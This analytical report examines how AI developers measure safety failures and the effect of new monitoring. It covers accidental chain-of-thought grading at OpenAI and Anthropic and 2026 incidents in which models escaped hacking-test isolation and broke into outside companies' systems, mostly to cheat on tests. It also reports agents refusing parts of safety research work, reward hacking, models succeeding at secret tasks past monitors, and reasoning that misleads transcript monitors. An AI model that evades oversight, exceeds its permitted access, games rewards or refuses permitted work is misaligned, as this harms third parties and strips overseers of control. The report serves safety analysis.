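Suppose a developer's models fail 100 times in a quarter and its check detects 30 per cent of the failures, so it reports 30. The next quarter, the models fail only 80 times, but a new check detects 60 per cent of the failures, so the developer reports 48. Reports have risen by 60 per cent, although failures have fallen by 20 per cent. Undetected failures have fallen even further, from 70 to 32.

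An outsider sees only the 30 and the 48, which fit very different histories:

| Share the new check detects | Failures implied by 48 reports | Change from 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | −20% |
| 48% | 100 | 0% |
| 40% | 120 | +20% |
| 30% | 160 | +60% |

It is more dangerous to mistake a fall in reported failures for an improvement in safety. If models become harder to monitor, as AISI found, an unchanged monitor can detect a smaller share of failures. If there were 120 failures and the monitor detected 20 per cent of them, the developer would report only 24 and appear to have become safer.

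Counts also change when a developer looks in more places or publishes more of what it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its monitoring to most other uses of AI agents inside the company, so its later counts may include kinds of failure it could not see before. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. A count of public reports would jump that month, but OpenAI had observed the behaviour over the previous six months.

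### What OpenAI's scanner found

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a training mistake that it had found by building a new check. The mistake concerned the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), that many monitors read. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the reasoning, it may mark the model down for writing about a plan to cheat. The model could then learn to stop writing about cheating but continue to cheat. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong pressure on its models' reasoning during training.

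*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had built a system to detect automatically when a model's reasoning was accidentally graded, and used it to scan past training runs. It found that some graders had been able to see the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

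OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. Letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores. A measure of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on this measure. In separate experiments, putting pressure on models' reasoning did not substantially change the properties OpenAI was tracking. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model.

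Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern about releasing these models that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3 per cent of the time just because their instructions are worded differently, which could hide a 1 per cent effect from seeing the reasoning.

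The reviewer also imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts and gets a worse score each time. That would be 15 in every million attempts (the review says 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error). With enough training, the model might learn to leave out such remarks while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the mistake had suppressed signs of this sort. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with its goals.

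Much depends on the size of the training runs, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer found the evidence reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects the company of choosing favourable facts.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic had already made the same kind of mistake. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and also affected two earlier models. Anthropic did not think this and other errors it had found posed significant risks at the time, but it admitted that its standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

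Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least the second separate technical error of its kind. An earlier one affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process enough after finding the earlier error to prevent another.

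Redwood Research also suggests that someone could probably have caught the 8 per cent error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders saw. The arithmetic supports this. If a share p of episodes is affected, the chance that 100 samples include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^100

A random sample of 100 cases has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one error if the error rate is 8 per cent, but only about a 1 per cent chance if the rate is 0.01 per cent. A developer therefore needs an automatic scanner to find errors that rare.

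In August, Anthropic published new estimates for several models, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The last column is calculated from these estimates using the same formula.

| Model | Share of training episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
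| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The shares are lower bounds. The estimate for Mythos Preview is below April's 8 per cent, but the two may not be comparable, because the August figures seem to count only episodes that Anthropic later used in training.

Anthropic also reached a more worrying conclusion about harm than OpenAI did. According to thezvi, it believes the exposure substantially damaged monitors' ability to rely on Mythos Preview's reasoning. One sign came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time, up from about zero for previous models.

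### Better detection or weak process?

Known errors rose because detection improved, not because safety temporarily fell. OpenAI's scanner could not have caused mistakes in training runs that had already finished, and the month a company announces an error is weak evidence of when it became careless. A developer can avoid this confusion by dating each failure to when it happened.

But developers are still responsible for the errors that better detection reveals. Both companies trained several models before they noticed what was happening, which is evidence that their earlier processes were weak.

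The evidence against Anthropic's process is stronger. Anthropic made its August estimates for several models in retrospect, so better detection since their training cannot by itself explain the differences between them. The estimates show no steady improvement, and the figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is ten times the one for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also acknowledged that it found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them. This is more troubling than the number of disclosures because it means the company overestimated how much it was detecting.

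In partial defence of Anthropic, Redwood Research notes that the company did not rely much on models' reasoning in its case for safety, and does not consider these errors typical of the company's safety work. Redwood also describes as speculative its estimate that a reliable process would have taken only a couple of person-weeks to build.

Ranking the two companies by how many errors they had disclosed would be a mistake. In its criticism of Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure. OpenAI then disclosed what its scanner had found. If outsiders punish companies for such disclosures without asking how the companies found the errors, other developers will have less reason to build scanners.

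### Using one check on both periods

The simplest way to remove a detection effect is to run the new check on old models. In the example at the start, the new check would find 60 of the 100 failures in the first quarter's records, compared with 48 in the second quarter:

48 / 60 = 0.8

So failures have fallen by 20 per cent. The developer can work this out without knowing what share of failures the check detects, provided the share is the same in both quarters. But if the newer model is harder to monitor and the check detects only 40 per cent of its failures, the 48 reports imply 120 failures, and safety has worsened.

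This method requires old records or old models. Anthropic keeps logs of all its models' attempts during reinforcement learning, which makes later investigations possible. OpenAI has added results from its newer monitoring tests to the published safety documents of existing models, including GPT-5.2.

A developer can also run both checks on the current model. Suppose the old check finds 30 failures, the new one finds 60, and 18 appear on both lists. The new check found 18 of the old check's 30, or 60 per cent. If it finds the same share of all failures, there are about 100 in total. The true number is probably higher, because two checks often miss the same difficult cases.

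Anthropic's April report compares two versions of one of its monitors on the same test sets. The newer version, which reasons in writing before giving its verdict, caught 100 per cent of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, up from 92 per cent. In another test, it caught 93 per cent of successful secret tasks, up from 70 per cent. But it caught only five of seven real examples of reckless or insecure behaviour, while the older version caught six.

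The share of internal activity that the monitor flagged rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent, more than threefold. Better detection probably doesn't explain all of this. On all but one of the test sets, the newer monitor caught at most 1.5 times as many cases, and Anthropic considers the exception less similar to its real setup. The two rates also come from different stages of Mythos Preview's use, so the activity itself may have changed. Another likely explanation is false alarms, which need their own term in the equation:

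R = F × d + a

Reported failures can include false alarms that people mistake for failures. Unless reviewers check what the monitor flags, a developer could mistake a rise in false alarms for better detection or worse behaviour.

### Planting known failures

A developer can estimate the share of failures it detects by planting known examples in the material its staff and monitors check, then counting how many they find.

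Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. For about 90 per cent of the kinds of hack tested, the monitor caught the hack often enough to treat it as a severe problem, which does not mean it caught 90 per cent of individual cases. When another model was given up to 50 attempts to disguise each hack, using feedback from the monitor, about 40 per cent of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically harsh.

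In a smaller test, Anthropic inserted five examples of harmful behaviour into a day's worth of flagged activity. The next stage of its system, which decides what researchers see, picked out four. With only five examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, running from 28 to 99 per cent. If a system with this result found eight real incidents, the total could plausibly be from eight to 28.

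Planted failures also cover only the kinds of failure that a developer's staff have thought of. Anthropic's auditors had found the problem in every previous major exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, but they missed a model that added flaws to code only after repeated use with the same memory file. A separate monitoring system did catch its behaviour.

Planting is particularly good at exposing a check that has stopped working. According to thezvi, Anthropic had misconfigured filters that were supposed to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. When a filter reports nothing, it may be broken or there may be nothing to report. A few planted transcripts would probably have revealed the problem.

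The people who tune a check should not see the planted examples, or they may improve its score on those examples without making it better at finding anything else. Similarly, Anthropic does not train models directly against its main audits and monitors, so that they can still serve as an independent test.

### Following a failure through to the response

A detected failure can still do harm if nobody acts on it. In two incidents at Anthropic, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the next stage did not pass them to a researcher. In another case, Claude agents refused parts of a safety research task, and staff found out only when they read the work three days later.

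The delays at the hospital in Pittsburgh suggest that a developer should measure the time from each failure to an effective response, as well as the share of failures it detects.

Together, these measures can help to separate a detection effect from a real decline:

| Measure | Detection effect | Temporary dip | Bad practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures caught | More | Fewer, then more than before | Fewer, with no recovery |
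| New check run on past models | Finds failures the old check missed | Misses known failures until staff improve it | Keeps missing known failures |
| False alarms per real failure | Similar or fewer | More until reviewers gain experience | More, with no recovery |
| Time to respond | Similar or shorter | Longer for a while | Longer, with no recovery |

Real cases can be mixed. For example, a monitor might detect more failures while its false alarms slow down the response.

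### Can any result count against the J-curve?

The early results of a bad practice can look like a temporary dip, so someone who believes in the J-curve can use it to excuse almost any result. If results are no better after a year, they can say the dip is a long one. Defenders of a new check can also attribute any rise in reported failures to better detection, even when they haven't measured detection.

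This objection holds if the developer predicts a J-curve without giving numbers. The developer has to state in advance how deep and how long it expects the dip to be, and what result would make it stop.

Suppose a developer plants 100 failures a month, and its old check catches 60. Before introducing a new check, the developer predicts that the number caught will stay at 50 or above, return to 60 by the third month and reach 75 by the sixth. It promises to restore the old check if the number falls below 50 or misses either target.

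The limits have to allow for chance. If a check really catches 60 per cent of such failures, the monthly result will typically vary by about five percentage points either way and fall below 50 per cent about once in 60 months. With only 20 planted failures a month, the result would typically vary by 11 percentage points, and the developer could easily mistake bad luck for a dip.

Anthropic's new controls aim to cut the exposure of models' reasoning from 2.7 per cent of training episodes to below 0.1 per cent, according to the investment platform Webull. To work as a test, a target like this also needs a deadline, a consequence for missing it and a fixed method of measurement. Without a fixed method, a better scanner could push the estimate above 0.1 per cent even as actual exposure fell.

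Promises made in advance help only if the developer keeps them when they become inconvenient. The blogger thezvi argues that companies should honour their safety thresholds even when a particular breach seems harmless, because they will be tempted to find excuses when rushing to release a model. Judgements made after the results are in can be hard to settle. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's decision to raise one of its risk levels as "genuinely contested inside the company".

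A missed deadline would show that this practice had not followed the curve its supporters predicted, which is enough reason to stop, though it would not prove that J-curves never happen. Even if the supporters have a good explanation, such as the release of a much more capable model halfway through the trial, the developer can restore the old check first and then decide whether to try the new one again.

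## What happened when AI developers tightened testing and oversight?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their research in 2026 while they tightened testing and oversight. Nothing they have disclosed suggests that the tightening made them worse at preventing harm. The harm occurred before the tightening, during tests of the models' hacking ability, because the precautions around those tests had fallen behind what the models could do.

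### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were mostly trying to cheat by finding the answers to test questions.

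OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, because a test of dangerous skills has to measure what a model can do without them. In a later experiment, it found that adding back ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

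| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and forbidden use of the internet | Did not make the significance clear to the leaders who later ran the response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked known weaknesses |
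| 7 July | – | Restarted the hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Investigated and began stopping the evaluations |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own models' part in it.

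OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning during many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It had not extended this monitoring to these evaluations, where it might have helped. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, about nine days earlier than the alert on 19 July.

That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

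### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. A few days later, AISI reported the incident in its own testing, which also involved an Anthropic model.

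In early August, CTV News reported a similar case at Meta, where an error by the testing company Irregular had given a model internet access. Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes an account in which Gemini ended each intrusion once it had identified the company as real.

These reports came out within about ten weeks of each other, but the incidents were more spread out. Anthropic started looking for cases because OpenAI had disclosed one. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it came across a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious.

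The rise in Anthropic's count from three to four was therefore a detection effect. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

### Was this a transitional dip?

The incidents could look like the bottom of a J-curve. Developers had adopted demanding new tests to make their models safer, and the tests did harm before developers learned to run them properly. If so, developers should expect fewer such incidents as they gain experience.

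A J-curve dip has to come from adopting a new practice, and there is little sign of that here. OpenAI describes the tests as routine. Unlike the older American factories, which dropped management practices, it had not removed an older check to make room for the tests. The change was in the models, which could now find previously unknown security flaws and work together for days to exploit them.

A better explanation is that hacking tests need complementary practices, which had not kept up. A test that removes a model's safeguards needs strong isolation, a monitor that covers the test, and staff who know when to stop it. OpenAI had based its isolation on what it understood about the threat at the time. Its monitor covered other work, and its rules allowed on-call staff to let a suspicious run continue.

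The tests also had faults. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept trying other methods. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they run it.

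The two explanations call for different responses. A developer in a transitional dip might reasonably carry on while its staff gain experience. If the complementary practices are missing, carrying on makes the danger worse, because each new model is better at exploiting the weaknesses this leaves. OpenAI's experience shows the risk. It restarted its evaluations on 7 July after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, and by the next day the agents had found another way out.

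Anthropic had a slightly different problem. In April, it began a company-wide effort to improve the security of its computing clusters, internal agents and model access. "What this work missed was evaluations," it later wrote. The effort failed to close a gap that already existed, since the January incident had happened about three months earlier. That timing counts against the idea that the effort caused a dip by drawing attention away from evaluations.

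### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then went through the affected work case by case to decide what could safely restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the wider response:

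- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. The run was still on hold on 26 August.
- It kept many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems.
- It required monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

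In the new monitor, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

The 20 per cent applies only to the computing that is monitored, not to all of the company's computing. If a developer uses 1,000 units of computing a day and monitors 300 of them, the monitoring uses 60 units, or 6 per cent of the total. That share would reach 20 per cent only if the developer monitored everything. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

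OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

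This is probably the most important change. It uses almost no computing power, but it does take research time. Suppose a developer has 20 of these severe alarms a month, its staff fail to settle half of them within 30 minutes, and each failure pauses work for four hours. The rule then pauses work for 40 hours a month. If the staff get better at recognising false alarms and settle three quarters in time, that falls to 20 hours. Research would slow at first and then partly regain its pace, while the developer stayed cautious throughout.

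The weak point is the person who decides whether an alarm is false. Anthropic had a separate system that flagged faulty training environments (training environments are the simulated tasks that models practise on in reinforcement learning). The company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left the faulty environments in use for longer. A responder with 30 minutes to decide, while colleagues wait to resume an expensive run, could make the same mistake.

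An hour is also a long time for an agent that works faster than a person. OpenAI is developing tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert quickly. Eventually, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have been doing much of this already. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that keeping close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". This supports the view that OpenAI was filling a gap, since it already monitored other work in much the same way.

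### Where the cost fell

OpenAI's response visibly slowed its research. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). In the example of the imaginary evaluation team, this is like holding back untested versions instead of releasing them on schedule.

The new monitoring was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls critical, which triggered stricter rules. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the measures were more than a reaction to the incident. The two-week pause therefore doesn't show how much time a developer loses by adopting a monitoring system, because it also includes the time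 OpenAI needed to repair its isolation and prepare for a more dangerous model.

Safety research slowed down too. Researchers who study dangerous behaviour often need the most capable models, agents that can run code and the same computing clusters as commercial projects. When OpenAI stopped work on those systems, it also stopped some of this research. It then gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new systems, which it would not have needed to do if only commercial projects had stopped.

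Giving safety work priority can help a lot with little harm to other work. Suppose a developer has 100 jobs to move, 20 of them for safety research, and can move one a day.

| Order of moving | Average wait for safety jobs | Average wait for other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.5 days | 50.5 days |
| Safety first | 10.5 days | 60.5 days |

On average, the safety jobs wait 40 days less and the other jobs wait only 10 days more, because the delay is spread over four times as many jobs.

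The tighter controls disrupted evaluations most directly. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test involved in the incident. Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. As with AISI's pause, the developers learned less about new models during these pauses, so pausing tests is much safer when the developer also holds back the models it would have tested.

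### Anthropic's pauses in April and August

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before the incidents. By the spring of 2026, it was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks no model could complete honestly. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards.

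In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, partly to prevent more accidental grading of models' reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and restored those only once they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

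Anthropic lost time and new features to the freeze, but there is no sign that it weakened existing checks. A later experiment suggests that the repairs were worth making. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

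The experiment doesn't show how much harm the April freeze prevented, because it used only environments with known faults, which in normal training would be mixed with many sound ones. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and it thinks the remaining faults may have contributed to the incidents that did occur.

The incidents led to a second round of pauses. In August, Anthropic told The Next Web that it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month, it had disclosed pausing higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic used the time to build a system that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training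 had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still awaited manual review.

### Did safety improve afterwards?

Anthropic has published more detailed evidence than OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning. It ran its new checks on the first three incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, caught two of the incidents but would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

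Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning have a serious weakness. If the model wrongly concludes that an action is harmless, its reasoning may lead the monitor to the same conclusion. A live monitor that blocks any unexpected use of the internet avoids this problem because it blocks the access whatever the model's reason for it.

Anthropic also recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after writing that the environment was simulated. This was correct, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

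The August changes don't fully explain the newer models' better results. Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning had been declining across its models for some time, which it attributes to changes in training. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not alerted it to misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests that resemble the incidents, so it should be better at catching a repeat, but it is much less certain how well it would catch a new kind of failure.

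### Slowing down without an incident

In November, Anthropic announced further measures, which it said were not prompted by any incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out what the company would do about it.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

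It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own calculations with the same group's model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

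| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

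The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. All the figures depend on one group's model, so the agreement between the two sets only weakly confirms them. Lifland also thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

The six-week delay has a small estimated effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve training methods, run smaller experiments and use existing models to help them, then apply what they learn when pretraining starts. Similarly, during a 14-day wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

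*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that 14 days is hopelessly short given the danger. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have reached a point in its normal cycle when it would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Ruling this out would require seeing the company's original training schedule.

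Amodei and the forecasters are partly measuring different things. A six-week delay can be a real commercial sacrifice even if it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days. If the aim is to have better security in place before a particular model exists, the delay's value depends on how much preparation Anthropic completes in that time. By that standard, it would fail if Anthropic started training in January without the improvements it had wanted.

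The 14-day wait has an advantage over the stoppages in August, because it restricts only research aimed at making models more capable. Safety researchers can use the new model straight away, so they gain a small head start. The two kinds of research will sometimes be hard to tell apart, though. For example, a better way of training models to follow instructions could make them both safer and more useful.

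### Do the costs fall with practice?

If safety practices follow a J-curve, they should take fewer resources or work better as developers learn to use them. The best figures on this come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These filters check conversations for attempts to misuse a model, particularly through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers worked well from the start, reducing the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests that Anthropic published in early 2025. But it took a lot of compute to run and refused some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the version Anthropic introduced in January 2026, which needs much less compute.

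| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of real traffic |

The first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 of every million harmless requests, and the second at most about 500. This improvement is less certain than the improvement in computing. The original increase of 0.38 points was not statistically significant. When Anthropic measured the older type of filter again for the 2026 paper, it found a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement may have come from earlier adjustments or a different way of measuring.

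Anthropic's filters for harmful exchanges became more expensive to run before they became cheaper. Its researchers found that attackers could get past the old design by spreading a harmful request over several parts of a conversation or disguising the answer, so they built a filter that read the whole exchange together. It cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old one, but testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often. They then added a cheap first stage that checked everything and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive filter. With further improvements, the final system cost about a fortieth as much to run as the expensive filter alone.

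This is one of the closest things to a J-curve in the developers' disclosures, but it was the cost that worsened for a while, and protection improved at each main step. The savings also came mostly from redesigning the system. A year of experience with the first version would probably not have cut a developer's computing costs by 95 per cent.

OpenAI's overhead of 20 per cent may not fall in the same way, because its monitor already uses lightweight detectors to decide what needs a closer look, and adopting these was one of the main sources of Anthropic's savings. Its task is also harder, since it must follow agents through long pieces of work and judge whether their actions exceed what they were asked to do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that by October had four automated layers, followed by human responders. More layers could raise the overhead,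 or lower it if the early ones reduce the later ones' workload enough.

Even large savings may not last if models keep improving. Anthropic had a cheap and robust misuse filter in January 2026, but by November the company was holding back new frontier models because its filters were not yet good enough for them.

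## When and in what order should new safety practices be adopted?

A developer should usually adopt a new safety practice early, before its models can do much harm, because a few months of poor safety performance do more damage when the models are more dangerous. It should also keep the old practice running until the new one has been shown to work. Exceptions include cases where the new practice will soon be out of date or the old one has already stopped working.

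### The cost of a bad quarter

Expected harm is the share of serious failures that a developer's checks miss, multiplied by the stakes and added up over time:

H = m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + m₃s₃ + m₄s₄

Here m is the miss rate in each quarter, and s, the stakes, is the harm that would follow if the checks missed everything. The stakes rise as models become more capable, gain more users and get access to more computer systems.

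Suppose the stakes double each quarter, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The old check misses 10 per cent of failures. The new one misses 16 per cent in its first quarter, while staff learn to use it, and 4 per cent after that. A developer that adopts it in the first quarter can expect this much harm:

16% × 1 + 4% × 2 + 4% × 4 + 4% × 8 = 0.72

The table compares this with later adoption. Its last column spreads the same total stakes evenly over the year.

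| When the new check starts | Harm if stakes are 1, 2, 4 and 8 | Harm if stakes are always 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Second quarter | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| Third quarter | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Fourth quarter | 1.98 | 1.73 |
| Never | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The new check's miss rate in its first quarter of use is six percentage points higher than the old check's would be, whenever the developer switches. Because the stakes rise over the year, this adds 0.06 units of harm if the switch comes at the start of the year and 0.48 if it comes at the end. A developer that has waited until the fourth quarter would do better not to switch, because the year ends before the new check improves.

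Adopting early is also better when the stakes stay the same, though by a smaller margin. Waiting another quarter avoids six percentage points of extra misses now but adds 12 next quarter, because the new check will then miss 16 per cent instead of 4. Waiting helps only if the stakes are about to fall by more than half, which is unlikely while models are improving quickly.

A longer horizon makes late adoption look better. If the calculation includes a fifth quarter with stakes of 16, adopting in the fourth quarter gives a total of 2.62, compared with 3.10 for never adopting. So it is rarely too late to adopt a practice that will stay useful.

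Many practices won't stay useful for long, though. Suppose the new check works for three quarters, including the bad first one, and then misses 10 per cent like the old one. Adopting it in the first quarter now gives 1.20, because the check loses its advantage just as the stakes reach 8. Adopting it in the second quarter still gives 0.90. A developer should therefore introduce lasting practices first, such as a rule about who can stop a release. If a test will soon be outdated, the developer should finish it shortly before the models it is meant for.

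These numbers are invented. No later improvement makes up for an irreversible failure, which is another reason to go through the bad quarter while the worst possible failure is still small.

### When the new check might not work

A developer rarely knows in advance whether a new check will end up better than the old one. If the new check still misses 16 per cent after a quarter and the developer restores the old one, the attempt raises expected harm only during that quarter. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to reduce expected harm overall, again assuming that stakes double each quarter.

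| When the trial starts | Extra harm if the check fails | Harm avoided if it works | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.06 | 0.78 | 7% |
| Second quarter | 0.12 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Third quarter | 0.24 | 0.24 | 50% |
| Fourth quarter | 0.48 | None | Not worthwhile |

Early on, a developer can reasonably try ideas that will probably fail, but by the third quarter it should switch only to something more likely than not to work.

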